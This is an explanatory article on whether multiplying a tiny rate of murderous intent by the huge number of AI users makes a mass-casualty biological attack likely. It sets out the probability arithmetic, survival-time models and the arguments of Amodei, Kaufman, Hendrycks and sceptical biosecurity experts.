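# Does a Tiny Rate of Destructive Intent Become Dangerous When Millions of People Use AI?

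## The calculation and what it assumes

Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate the danger of misuse by multiplication. Very few people want to kill on a mass scale, and most of them lack the skill to do it. AI systems that answer technical questions and carry out technical work could make that skill available to anyone with an account. Hundreds of millions of people already use such systems, so even a tiny fraction with murderous intent would be a large number of people. These writers argue that many of them would try and that one would eventually succeed. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, making a similar argument in January 2026 about a risk "added up across millions of people and a few years of time". Most of the literature concerns biological attacks, because a disease can go on spreading long after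 the attacker has stopped.

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) applied this reasoning to biotechnology before today's chatbots existed. It started from the observation that few people have ever been able to end technical civilisation, and that biotechnology might give similar power to "thousands or millions of individuals". Its model had two parameters, the lethality of a civilisation's biotechnology and what Sotos called its psychosociology. Even with optimistic values for the psychosocial parameter, the model gave humanity a median survival time of decades to centuries.

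### From a rate to a number of attempts

The simplest version of the calculation multiplies two numbers. The exposed population, N, is the number of people to whom the argument applies, such as all users of an AI system or only those able to carry out an attack. The intent rate, p, is the share of those people who would attempt mass destruction in a given year if they had the means. The product, Np, is the expected number of attempts in a year, meaning the average over many imagined years with the same N and p. For a million people and an intent rate of one in a million, the expected number is 1.

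That does not make one attempt certain. Each person has a probability of 1 − p of making no attempt. If nobody's decision affects anybody else's, the probability that all N people refrain is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times, or (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one attempt is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)^N

When p is tiny, 1 − p is almost exactly e^(−p), where e is about 2.718, so the whole expression is close to 1 − e^(−Np). With this approximation, the chance depends only on the product Np, so a million people at a rate of one in a million give the same answer as a billion people at a rate of one in a billion.

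When the expected number is 1, the chance of at least one attempt is 63%. Nobody makes an attempt in 37% of such years, exactly one person does in another 37%, and two or more do in the remaining 26%. With ten million people, the expected number is 10 and the chance of at least one attempt is 99.995%. This chance rises steeply at first, reaching 50% at about 700,000 people and 95% at three million, then flattens because a probability cannot exceed 100%. The expected number keeps rising in proportion to the population.

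OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, claimed 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (29 September 2026). At a rate of one in a million, that gives 1,200 expected attempts a year. The formula then puts the chance of a year with no attempt at roughly one in 10^521. Nobody should be that confident about human behaviour, which is a good reason to examine the inputs closely.

One in a million is a round number used for illustration, not a measurement. At that rate, the calculation predicts more than three attempts a day. A rate of one in a billion gives 1.2 expected attempts a year and a 70% chance of at least one. One in a hundred billion gives 0.012 expected attempts a year, or one in about eighty years, and the chance of at least one in a given year is about 1.2%. Intuitively, all three rates mean "hardly anyone", but they predict very different numbers of attempts.

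### Wish, attempt and success

A wish, here, is a desire to see mass death. People voice such wishes in threats, online posts and conversations with chatbots, and most do nothing further. An attempt is a real effort to carry out an attack, and a success is an attempt that causes the intended mass harm. The product Np gives the number of attempts only if everyone in the exposed population has the means to make one. If most people lack the means, Np gives the number who would try if they could, which is a much larger and much less visible group.

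In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, suggested that people should first ask about terrorism "why there is so little of it". His answer was that most people do not want to commit it. Steph Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said in the same article that people who have the skill do not necessarily want to use it. She put the number of biological attacks in history at fewer than a couple of dozen.

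Her figure is not quite a fair test of the calculation's 1,200 attempts a year, because the intent rate describes what people would do with means that almost nobody has had. The low historical count could come from a scarcity of intent, of means, or both, and two dozen cases are too few to tell which. Batalis similarly concluded that such a short record makes it hard to say whether the barrier is knowledge or something else.

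The gap between attempt and success is easier to document. In 1995 Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway. According to Transformer, the attack killed 14 people and severely injured 50, while the group's original plan could have killed hundreds and possibly thousands. This was clearly an attempt, but whether it succeeded depends on how many deaths count as success, so anyone calculating the chance of "at least one success" has to set that threshold beforehand and keep to it.

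The calculation accounts for this gap with a third input, the success rate s, which is the probability that one attempt causes the intended mass harm. The expected number of successes is Nps, and the chance of at least one is close to 1 − e^(−Nps). If one attempt in ten thousand succeeds, the 1,200 expected attempts lead to 0.12 expected successes, and the chance of at least one success in a year is about 11%.

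An 11% yearly chance of mass death would be terrible, but it is far below the near-certainty that someone will make an attempt. The whole difference comes from the assumed success rate, which is as illustrative as the intent rate. A success rate of one in a thousand would give 1.2 expected successes a year and a 70% chance of at least one. A rate of one in a hundred thousand would give 0.012 expected successes and a 1.2% chance.

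AI can change the result in two ways. It can enlarge the exposed population by giving people who could never have mounted a serious attack enough help to try one. It can also raise the chance of success for people who would have tried anyway, an increase the field calls uplift. Only the change that AI makes is a risk from AI. If the same 1,200 attempts would have succeeded one time in twenty thousand without AI, the yearly chance of at least one success would already have been 5.8%, and AI would account for slightly less than half of the full 11%.

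### Per year or per lifetime, and who counts

The intent rate is a yearly figure, but someone who hears "one person in a million would do it" may well take it to mean one person in a million over a whole life. If that lifetime rate is spread over sixty adult years, the 1,200 attempts a year become 20, the expected successes fall from 0.12 a year to 0.002, and the yearly chance of at least one success falls from 11% to 0.2%. Over a decade, the yearly reading gives 1.2 expected successes and a 70% chance of at least one, while the lifetime reading gives 0.02 and 2%.

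The exposed population is just as hard to define. OpenAI's post refers to "users", while Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026), a live blog of the company's event, reports OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that 1.2 billion *people* use ChatGPT every week. The two numbers can differ because one person can hold several accounts and a family can share one. A weekly count also leaves out anyone who logs in once a month. Some counts cover more than ChatGPT. An earlier OpenAI figure of one billion active users included all of the company's AI platforms, mainly ChatGPT but also its programming tool Codex, according to Business Novinite's Bulgarian report *OpenAI има над 1 млрд. активни потребители за по-малко от 4 години*.

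The user count also changes. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users. An increase from 900 million to 1.2 billion adds 300 expected attempts a year at the illustrative rate. But the 300 million new users already existed, with whatever intentions they had, before they signed up. The larger count can mean that more people have the tool, but it is not evidence that there are more would-be killers in the world.

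Another choice is to count only people with the relevant training instead of all users. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) does this, and its results vary widely with the assumptions. It uses Sotos's count of about 180,000 people who each published five or more scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and assumes each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a plague that ends civilisation. The expected number of such plagues is then 0.18 a year, and the median lifespan of civilisation, the time by which the chance of one reaches one half, is 3.8 years. The paper then considers the objection that knowledge is not enough without a great deal of money. Replacing the 180,000 people with 2,755 entities raises the median lifespan to 251 years. If just one of those entities has a 15% yearly chance, the median drops to 4.2 years.

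The paper's "one in a million" is the chance of *creating* the plague, so it already includes the intent, the attempt and much of the success. The illustrative figure of one in a million above covers intent alone. Multiplying it by the illustrative one-in-ten-thousand chance of success gives one in ten billion per person per year, ten thousand times lower than the paper's rate. For the same 180,000 researchers, the paper's rate implies a yearly risk of about 16%, and the illustrative figures imply about 0.002%.

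The table applies that illustrative pair to different populations. The rate is the same in every row except the lifetime row, which spreads one in a million over sixty years.

| Exposed population | Expected attempts per year | Expected successes per year | Chance of a success within a year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion weekly users | 1,200 | 0.12 | 11% | 70% |
| 1.2 billion weekly users, lifetime rate | 20 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 2% |
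| 50 million subscribers | 50 | 0.005 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 180,000 genetics researchers | 0.18 | 0.000018 | 0.002% | 0.02% |

The estimate in the bottom row is surely too low, because it uses the same success rate for trained researchers as for the general public. If a researcher's attempt succeeded one time in ten, the yearly chance for that group would be 1.8%, more than three times the figure for 50 million subscribers. A small skilled group can pose more risk than a large unskilled one, which is a reason to estimate the risk group by group.

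### Four assumptions

The arithmetic is sound. Whether it describes the world depends on four conditions, each of which enters at a particular step.

Multiplying N by the intent rate p assumes that p stays the same from year to year and is the same in a billion other people as in the group used to estimate it. The rate may instead vary with who is in the population, what other attackers have recently done, or what means are available. In that case there is no single p to multiply by, and an estimate from one group does not apply to another.

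The calculation assumes that *capability does not depend on intent*. Capability here means the skill, resources and help, including help from AI, that a person needs to carry out an attack. Using one success rate for everyone is valid only if would-be attackers are about as capable as other users. Suppose that one user in ten thousand could carry out an attack. If 1,200 would-be attackers are as capable as other users, the expected number of capable attackers is 0.12. If they are a tenth as likely to be capable, the figure is 0.012, and if they are ten times as likely, it is 1.2.

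*Attempts are independent.* Raising 1 − p to the power N is valid only if one person's attempt or success does not change the probability of another's. Imitation would break this condition, as would a crackdown after a first attack. Not knowing the true rate also breaks it, because an error in p applies to all 1.2 billion people at once. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the intent rate is zero and a 1% chance that it is one in ten thousand. The average rate is still one in a million, so the expected numbers are still 1,200 attempts and 0.12 successes. But the chance of at least one attempt is now 1%, where the formula gave near-certainty, and the chance of at least one success is also 1%, where it gave 11%.

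*Attempts add up to near-certain success.* An 11% chance in one year becomes "a matter of time" only if the yearly risk (the probability of at least one successful attack in a year, given none before) stays at or near that level. At a constant 0.12 expected successes a year, the chance of at least one passes one half in the sixth year and reaches 97% after thirty years. Sotos applied the same logic to civilisations and calculated that only one in 10^24 would remain after 80 times the median survival time, since their number would halve 80 times. He offered this as a possible reason why nobody has found signs of other civilisations among the stars. His calculation assumes that the survivors of each halving have done nothing to lower the risk.

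## The case that a major attack is a matter of time

Dario Amodei set out a full version of this case on 26 January 2026, in an essay on the dangers of powerful AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, called the essay a must-read, though more for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei is describing what he expects if the world takes no precautions, so the remedies also affect how to read his forecast.

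### Motive and ability

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei begins his discussion of misuse by assuming that AI systems do what their users want, rather than turning against people on their own, and that anyone can rent one with the abilities of a genius. He expects many of the results to be good, but he worries that the same help would reach the few people who want to kill on a large scale.

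Mass destruction requires both a motive and the ability to act on it, an idea Amodei takes from an essay the computer scientist Bill Joy wrote 25 years earlier. As long as only a small number of highly trained people have the ability, the risk that any one person will cause a catastrophe is limited. A disturbed loner can carry out a school shooting, Amodei writes, but probably cannot build a nuclear weapon or release a plague.

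He also suggests that people with the motive may be less likely than average to have the ability, and vice versa. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. Such a person would need pure malice, an intense grievance or some mental instability to throw that away.

Amodei names three exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly twenty years. Bruce Ivins, an American biodefence researcher, seems to have carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo subway attack, obtained sarin. None of them used a contagious disease, and Amodei thinks this is because even they lacked the ability to make or obtain one. Three cases cannot establish a correlation, and skilled people can have murderous intent too, as Ivins's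 case suggests. Amodei claims only that skill and murderous intent may be negatively correlated.

This makes Amodei's argument more careful than plain multiplication, which assumes that would-be attackers are as capable as everyone else. He thinks they have been less capable so far, and that this gap has protected people. If they have been a hundred times less likely than average to have the skill, plain multiplication would have overestimated the number of capable attackers a hundredfold. He can therefore accept that it would have been wrong in the past and still fear that it will be right in the future.

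In Amodei's account, AI would give the disturbed loner the ability of a PhD virologist, who is unlikely to share the loner's motive. Besides reciting facts, the system he imagines would guide a person of average ability through a process lasting weeks or months and help when something goes wrong, much as technical support helps someone with a broken computer.

*Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on methods for analysing AI risk, credits an earlier version of this point to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky argued that few if any people both know how to make a biological weapon and want to use one, but that AI could give the skills to those who want to.

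The evidence that AI can already do this is weaker than the argument requires. Amodei reports that Anthropic's measurements as of mid-2025 suggested AI models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. He says models were probably approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a science or engineering degree, but no biology degree, through the whole process. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) reports that some leading systems without biological safeguards already outperformed experts on numerous virology tests, though such tests measure knowledge, which is only one part of capability.

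If a tripling held for every attempt, it would raise the yearly chance of at least one success from 11% to 30%, assuming the illustrative 1,200 attempts a year and an initial success rate of one in ten thousand. But tripling a zero chance leaves it at zero. A doubled or tripled success rate is evidence that people who already had some chance now have a better one. The claim that AI can turn an unskilled loner into the equivalent of a virologist goes much further, and it was still a forecast when Amodei wrote.

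### Why one person is enough

Amodei worries that there may be many malicious but otherwise average people, and that if they have an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it". He never estimates what share of people have such intent. He accepts that many of them might lack the patience for a months-long project, but calls this "very flimsy protection", because even an extremely rare motive "only has to materialize once".

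The argument depends mostly on the idea that attackers need to succeed only once, which is more worrying the more people try. If 1,200 people a year attempt an attack, defenders who stop 99.9% of them will still miss an average of 1.2 a year. To keep the yearly risk below 1%, defenders would have to hold the success rate to about one in 120,000, and few human institutions are that reliable. The argument fails if attempts are rare, since at one attempt a year a success rate of one in a hundred would keep the risk at 1%.

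One successful attack with a contagious disease can do more harm than one with other weapons, such as explosives, because infected people carry the disease beyond the place where it was released. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) shows how fast a disease can spread with the example of the omicron variant of COVID-19, which infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its detection. Amodei argues that attackers have the advantage because a disease spreads by itself, while vaccination and treatment require people to organise quickly.

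Amodei writes that he would bet against an attack happening the moment one becomes possible. He worries about the risk "added up across millions of people and a few years of time". These positions are consistent. With a made-up risk of 5% a year, a bet against an attack in any particular year would have a 95% chance of winning, but the chance of at least one attack would be 23% over five years and 64% over twenty.

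Over the same few pages, though, Amodei makes two claims of different strength. "Sooner or later" implies that an attack is nearly certain if people wait long enough, but he concludes only that the danger of a major attack is serious, and that one could cause millions of casualties or even more. The weaker claim needs far less support, and someone who doubts that an attack is inevitable can accept it. Suppose the chance of an attack that kills ten million people is 1% over the next decade. The attack would probably not happen, but the expected loss would be 100,000 deaths, or 10,000 a year, which would justify substantial spending on prevention.

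Amodei runs a company that sells the technology he is warning about, so he has a commercial reason to play down its danger. He also has reasons to exaggerate it, since warnings about what AI can do advertise its power, and strict rules can favour companies that already meet them. Some of his conduct counts against the view that his warnings are self-serving. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous biological answers, and he reports that for some models they account for close to 5% of the cost of serving users. He also supported transparency laws that exempt smaller companies. His interests do not affect the logic of motive and ability, which anyone can check, but they matter for the measurements of uplift, which come from Anthropic itself.

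If AI removes the barrier of ability, companies can try to restore it by making their systems refuse dangerous requests. Amodei therefore wants safeguards on models, followed by laws that begin with transparency and become more specific as evidence accumulates. He also wants better defences, such as early detection and faster vaccines, though he expects the least from these for now. He fears that safeguards will erode, because a company can save money by dropping its classifiers while everyone shares the danger.

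Hendrycks and colleagues argue that when many groups can each release something dangerous, the outcome may depend on the least cautious group. For example, a research team might publish an AI system with biological skills because its members believe the benefits outweigh the risks. If they are wrong, nobody can take the system back. So the "only once" logic applies to careless developers as well as to murderers, and an attacker has to get past only the safeguards of the least protected system available.

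### Why the past may be a poor guide

The obvious objection is that very few people have ever tried anything like this, and those who did killed few people. Jeff Kaufman, who works on the early detection of engineered pandemics, addressed this objection in *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* (2023). The title borrows a machine learning term for a case unlike anything in the data a system learned from.

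Kaufman starts by conceding that the historical record is reassuring. The deadliest terrorist attack, on 11 September 2001, killed about 3,000 people. The deadliest biological attack by an individual or small group, the anthrax attack of the same year, killed five. Accidents and natural disasters have killed far more. Dam failures after Typhoon Nina in 1975 killed between 25,000 and 250,000 people, and the Black Death killed between 75 and 200 million. He acknowledges that it is a strong claim to say that a small group might one day kill everyone when none has killed more than five people with a biological weapon.

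Kaufman nevertheless expects the future to differ, because falling barriers would change who attempts attacks. Terrorists have mostly used violence as a political tool, but he is thinking about people who believe that the world would be better without humans, perhaps out of concern for animals, ecosystems or the suffering that human life involves. They might regard an attack that killed a thousand people as pointless cruelty, and would have no reason to attempt anything until they believed they could kill nearly everyone.

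If Kaufman is right, we can infer almost nothing about how many such people exist from their absence from the record, because neither ten nor ten thousand of them would have made an attempt so far. The type is not purely hypothetical, since a group called R.I.S.E. wanted to protect nature by destroying most of humanity with biological weapons, but lacked the capability. Kaufman cannot say how many such people there are. He writes that the belief is uncommon but "not that rare", and that it is disproportionately common among serious, engineering-minded people, but he gives no survey or count for either statement. Holding a bleak view of humanity is also very different from spending years on a secret plan to end it.

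The record is also too short to show how often people who do have the skill would attack. By a statistical rule of thumb, after *n* trials without an event, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*, because any higher rate would have produced at least one event with about 95% probability or more. Suppose that 30,000 people had been able to start an engineered pandemic for the past ten years and none had done so. That is 300,000 person-years without an event, so the rate could still be as high as one in 100,000 per person per year, or an average of 0.3 pandemics a year from the whole group. Ten years without an attack would make higher rates unlikely, but it would be consistent with any lower rate, including zero.

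This protects Kaufman's argument from the historical objection, but it also means that he cannot use the past as evidence that the risk is high. His case then depends on whether such people exist, whether they would act and whether the technology will advance far enough. He declined to make the full argument about the technology in public because it might help an attacker, and relied instead on the judgement of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. That is reasonable, but readers cannot check an important step in his argument.

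Kaufman has also accepted that in 2023 people with expertise and access to top laboratories were more worrying than members of the public with a chatbot. He expected this to change because the number of people in top laboratories is roughly constant while biology becomes accessible to everybody else. Like Amodei, he is therefore concerned about growth in the number of capable people.

### Is the risk proportional to the number of capable people?

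In an overview for the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens. They write that the chance of an engineered pandemic killing millions is "proportional to the number of people with the skills and access" to make one. AI assistants could multiply that number by ten, a hundred or a thousand, and Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the risk would grow by the same factor.

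If each of the 30,000 had, for illustration, a one-in-a-billion chance per year of causing such a pandemic, we would expect one about every 33,000 years. If AI made a hundred times as many people capable, we would expect one about every 330 years, and with a thousand times as many, one about every 33 years. Most people could then expect to see one in their lifetime, even though no individual had become more murderous.

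Strictly, only the *expected number* of pandemics rises in proportion to the number of capable people, but at these low rates the chance of at least one rises almost as fast. A bigger question is whether the newly capable people resemble the 30,000 who were capable before, because the proportionality holds only if they do.

Amodei's argument implies that attempts could grow faster than the number of capable people. Long training and good careers have filtered the existing experts, and that filter disappears if AI gives the same ability to the general public. Suppose that three million newcomers each had a one-in-ten-million chance of making an attempt in a year, a hundred times the experts' rate. There would be 0.3 attempts a year instead of 0.00003, a ten-thousandfold increase from a roughly hundredfold increase in capable people.

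The newcomers would probably also be worse at it. If only one in a hundred of their attempts succeeded, while every attempt by an expert did, the expected successes would fall to 0.003 a year, and the risk would have grown a hundredfold after all. The two effects cancel here only because of the numbers chosen. Nobody has measured either one, so proportionality is best treated as a simple default. It identifies the right quantity to watch, the number of capable people, but not how much danger each additional person adds.

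Hendrycks and colleagues offer one measure of how fast that quantity might grow. They report that the cost of gene synthesis, the manufacture of custom DNA, has halved approximately every 15 months, a pace that would cut it by a factor of 256 over ten years. Cost is only one of the barriers, so a fall in price does not produce an equal rise in the number of people who can use the material. But falling costs do mean that the 30,000 figure, however accurate it was when estimated, should grow even without help from AI.

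### From a yearly risk to a survival time

If the risk adds up over the years, how long can people expect to wait for a major attack? Two researchers tried to answer this for civilisations in general, to explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that the galaxy seems to have room for many intelligent species, yet nobody has found a sign of one.

The mathematician Joshua Cooper argued in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013) that any species able to build rockets also has computers good enough to decipher its own genetic chemistry. It does so almost at once, and then some individual uses the knowledge to design a disease that kills everyone. On this view, a major attack is a matter of time for every technical civilisation, and the evidence is that we have detected no others. But there are many possible explanations for that, including that intelligent life is extremely rare, so it lends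 little support to Cooper's.

Sotos gave a formula for the wait in a 2019 paper in the *International Journal of Astrobiology*. In his model, E is the number of people or groups who each have the means to end civilisation, and P is the probability that each of them will use those means in a given year. In the terms of the earlier calculation, E is an exposed population that contains only capable people, P is their intent rate, and the success rate is 100%.

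The derivation starts from the earlier formula for a year in which nobody acts. All E people refrain for a year with probability (1 − P)^E, provided that their decisions are independent. They all refrain for y years in a row with that probability multiplied by itself y times. So the chance that civilisation survives for y years is:

C(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey)

The exponent Ey is the number of person-years for which people held the power to end civilisation. In this model, a thousand people holding that power for one year are exactly as dangerous as one person holding it for a thousand years.

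To find the median survival time, set C(y) equal to one half and take logarithms of both sides, which gives Ey × ln(1 − P) = −0.693. When P is tiny, ln(1 − P) is almost exactly −P, so:

y ≈ 0.7 / (EP)

The average survival time is longer than the median because a few lucky civilisations last a very long time. Sotos showed that the average stays just below 1/(EP).

If a million people each have a one-in-a-billion chance per year of using such a weapon, EP is 0.001, the median survival time is about 700 years, and the risk within ten years is 1%. The model gives the same results for ten thousand people who each have a one-in-ten-million chance per year. The second group is a hundredth the size, but each person in it is a hundred times as likely to use the weapon, so EP is still 0.001.

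A civilisation with a median lifetime of 700 years is as likely to end next year as in any later year it reaches, so the early years are not safe. With the same EP, the risk within the first century is about 10%.

Sotos estimated E by counting the people who had written articles on genetic techniques listed in PubMed, a public database of biomedical research. The total, about 180,000, is a sensible but rough proxy for the number of people with advanced skills. Some people who publish do little laboratory work themselves, some skilled people never publish, and skill in genetics is different from the ability to end civilisation. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate of 30,000, one sixth as many, which makes the median survival time six times longer at the same P.

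The table gives the median survival time for several values of each input. The values of P are illustrative.

| People with the means (E) | P = one in a billion per year | P = one in 100 million per year | P = one in 10 million per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 23,000 years | 2,300 years | 230 years |
| 180,000 | 3,900 years | 390 years | 39 years |
| 3 million | 230 years | 23 years | 2.3 years |
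| 30 million | 23 years | 2.3 years | 12 weeks |

Sotos's headline result, a median of decades to centuries, corresponds in the 180,000 row to a P between roughly one in 100 million and one in ten million. The result depends on P as much as on E, but PubMed data provide no information about P. If one geneticist in a billion would do it each year, the same count of authors gives a median of thousands of years.

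Sotos acknowledges that his model assumes the weapon never fails. If only one use in ten ended civilisation, the median would rise from 700 years to 7,000. The model also sets a higher bar than Amodei does, since a disease could kill millions of people without ending technical civilisation. The attack Amodei fears could therefore come much sooner than the one Sotos models, even with the same people and motives.

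The other limit that Sotos admits is that E and P stay constant, and relaxing it can strengthen the case considerably. Suppose that 30,000 people have the means today, that each has a one-in-100-million chance of using them each year, and that the number of such people doubles every five years. The median survival time would be about 42 years, compared with 2,300 years if the number stayed at 30,000. By then, nearly ten million people would have the means. Most of the risk comes in the last few doublings, so the early decades would look safe, with an accumulated risk of only about 3% after twenty years.

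## The case that counting ill-intentioned users misleads

In Sotos's formula, the danger grows with the number of people who have the means to cause a catastrophe. That number differs from the number of people with an AI account, which several specialists in terrorism and biological weapons consider a poor guide to the danger. Most of them accept that AI could help an attacker. They object that counting users gives great weight to people who would never try, or would fail, and almost none to the few who might succeed.

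### Why there is so little terrorism

David Manheim told Transformer that terrorism is rare because most people do not want to commit it. "They're busy," he said. According to the article, people who do want to rarely have the expertise and resources to build a lethal biological weapon. Amodei also thinks motive and ability have rarely coincided in the past, but he expects AI to bring them together. The sceptics point out that the spread of biological training has not led to many attacks so far.

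American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, according to Transformer, yet the anthrax letters of 2001 remain the deadliest biological attack in modern US history. At that pace, people who earned these doctorates since 2001 have lived a combined three million or so years since graduating, and none of them has carried out a deadlier attack. When an event hasn't happened in *n* trials, a rule of thumb puts the upper limit on its true rate at about 3/*n*, so the rate of deadlier attacks by this group is probably no higher than one in a million per person per year.

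That is less reassuring than it sounds, because one in a million is also the illustrative intent rate that produced 1,200 attempts a year. Most of these graduates never learned anything that would help an attacker. If only one in a hundred did, the relevant person-years fall to 30,000, and the rate among them could be as high as one in 10,000. The record also doesn't cover people whom AI might make capable without years of training.

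Violent people also have easier options. *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, by Al Mauroni, who writes a newsletter on biodefence policy, describes the typical threat in these discussions as a disturbed loner with a high school education. Mauroni asks why such a person would not simply buy a rifle and attack a shopping mall. An intent rate based on the number of mass shooters would include many people who want to kill but would never spend months on a difficult technical project. If 99 in 100 chose the simpler weapon, the 1,200 expected attempts would fall to 12.

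This objection does not apply to the people Jeff Kaufman worried about, who want to end humanity and could not do so with a rifle. The choice of weapon also depends on how hard each one is to use, so the share of violent people who prefer guns could fall if AI made the alternatives easier to use.

### What information cannot supply

Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) argued against alarm on practical grounds in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article sponsored by the US State Department. Responding to a run of headlines about chatbots and biological weapons, they wrote that much of the information a chatbot could offer, and perhaps all of it, was already available to anyone with above-average search skills, and that information had never been enough. Living organisms change and respond unpredictably to handling, so a weapons developer has to learn by long trial and error. They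 concluded that the skill needed is a greater barrier than the materials.

They also argued from history that if biological weapons were simple to develop, more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded with them. Violent groups have instead used only basic methods, as when a cult contaminated salad bars with salmonella. Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack supports the point about organisation, although sarin is a chemical weapon. Manheim told Transformer that the group had made the sarin but had not worked out how to use it effectively.

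Three months later, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the published research and reached a similar conclusion. They wrote that access to information is usually an early stage in a long process, and that they knew of no study that had measured how a chatbot's information affects the later stages. They cited an estimate that only 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. They used this figure as evidence that attacks would remain unlikely, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues had used it to warn that AI could make the group a thousand times larger. Both uses are reasonable, and the disagreement is over whether AI can add people to that group.

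Opinion about the AI systems themselves has shifted since 2024. According to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenAI judged in April 2025 that its models were approaching the point where they could substantially increase the likelihood and frequency of bioterrorism. Futurism reports that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with US government backing, concluded that year that models released in 2024 "can meaningfully contribute to biological weapons development". By September 2026, technology firms were rushing to reduce the threat, according to Semafor's *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (2026), which summarised reporting by the *Financial Times*.

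Lentzos and colleagues limited their comments on chatbots to AI "as it currently exists", and these warnings have made those comments outdated. Their claim about skill has held up better. In one trial, novices with a mid-2025 chatbot did not do significantly better at laboratory tasks than novices with the internet alone. AI companies now draw the same distinction in their own defence. Alex Sanderford of Anthropic told the *New York Times* that producing "plausible-sounding text" is very different from giving someone what they would need to act, though Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so.

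Skill may be less distinct from information than the sceptics suppose. Transformer reports that OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, which experts had thought could be learned only through years of practice. Jasper Götting, whose non-profit SecureBio introduced the test, suggested that people may call knowledge "tacit" when it consists of many scattered facts that no one can hold in mind at once. AI can supply some of what Lentzos and colleagues classed as skill if he is right, but it still cannot supply manual dexterity, a laboratory or colleagues willing to keep the work secret.

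### States and organised groups

In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026), Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and the biosecurity researcher Cassidy Nelson agree that AI has lowered the barriers to engineering a pandemic. But they object that companies and their advisers concentrate on a single "lone wolf virus terrorist", which leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined".

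Hersman and Nelson also think that a test for help with a pandemic virus is a poor test for help with other weapons, because chemical weapons, explosives and non-contagious diseases involve different technical steps. These weapons could kill many people without causing a global catastrophe. Some AI companies publish tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic but give no details for chemical or explosive attacks. Hersman and Nelson warn that someone who explores such an attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one, so safety systems built only for the worst case could miss the early signs.

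Multiplying a rate of destructive intent by the number of users encourages a narrow focus on how many users are ill-intentioned. A government weapons programme might appear among 1.2 billion ChatGPT users as a few dozen accounts, or not at all, yet it could have a budget, a staff and years to work. A rate such as one in a million doesn't describe how a government decides to attack. The calculation also leaves out successful attacks that kill fewer people than a chosen threshold.

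But Hersman and Nelson's argument concerns how to divide attention, and it does not show that the risk from lone attackers is small. If that risk really were 11% a year, it would deserve all the attention it gets. They call the neglected threats "more probable" without estimating the probability of those threats or of lone attacks.

Mauroni shares their view that the field is fixated on AI-made pandemics, but he doubts much of the rest. He argues that states with biological weapons programmes could manage with what they already have, so they have little reason to ask an AI for something new. He also challenges readers to name one existing terrorist group with such ambitions. This challenge is stronger for the present than for the past, since Aum Shinrikyo and R.I.S.E. both had them. He would rather use intelligence work against the few actors who have both the capability and the intent than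 regulate AI data centres.

### A model of the whole chain

In *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson tried to work out whether many weak attackers are more dangerous than a few strong ones. They model an attack as a chain of N steps from an actor's intention to a biological event. The actor, which can be a person, a group or a government, has to get through every step.

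The chance of passing a step rises with an actor's power, roughly their skill and resources, along an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. The chance stays near zero for weak actors, climbs steeply, then levels off near certainty for strong ones. Power follows a power law, in which very many actors have a little and very few have a great deal.

If an actor of power x passes one step with probability s(x), and passing one step does not affect the chance of passing the next, the chance of passing them all is:

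s(x)^N

Many curves have the right shape. A simple one, for illustration, is:

s(x) = x² / (x² + d²)

Here d, the difficulty of a step, is the power at which an actor has a 50% chance of passing it. An actor with a third of that power passes 10% of the time, and one with three times that power passes 90% of the time.

Suppose the only actors are weak ones, who make the 1,200 attempts a year from the earlier calculation, and strong ones, such as governments or wealthy organisations, who make one attempt a century, or 0.01 a year. The expected successes a year are then 1,200 × 0.1^N for the weak actors and 0.01 × 0.9^N for the strong ones.

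| Steps (N) | Expected successes per year, weak actors | Expected successes per year, strong actors | Weak actors' share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.000012 | 0.0043 | 0.3% |
| 6 | 0.0012 | 0.0053 | 18% |
| 5 | 0.012 | 0.0059 | 67% |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.0066 | 95% |
| 2 | 12 | 0.0081 | 99.9% |

If weak actors make 120,000 attempts for every attempt by a strong one, they account for only 0.3% of successes when the chain has eight steps, but 95% when it has four. Weak actors succeed at the four-step chain once in ten thousand attempts, which is the rate assumed in the earlier calculation.

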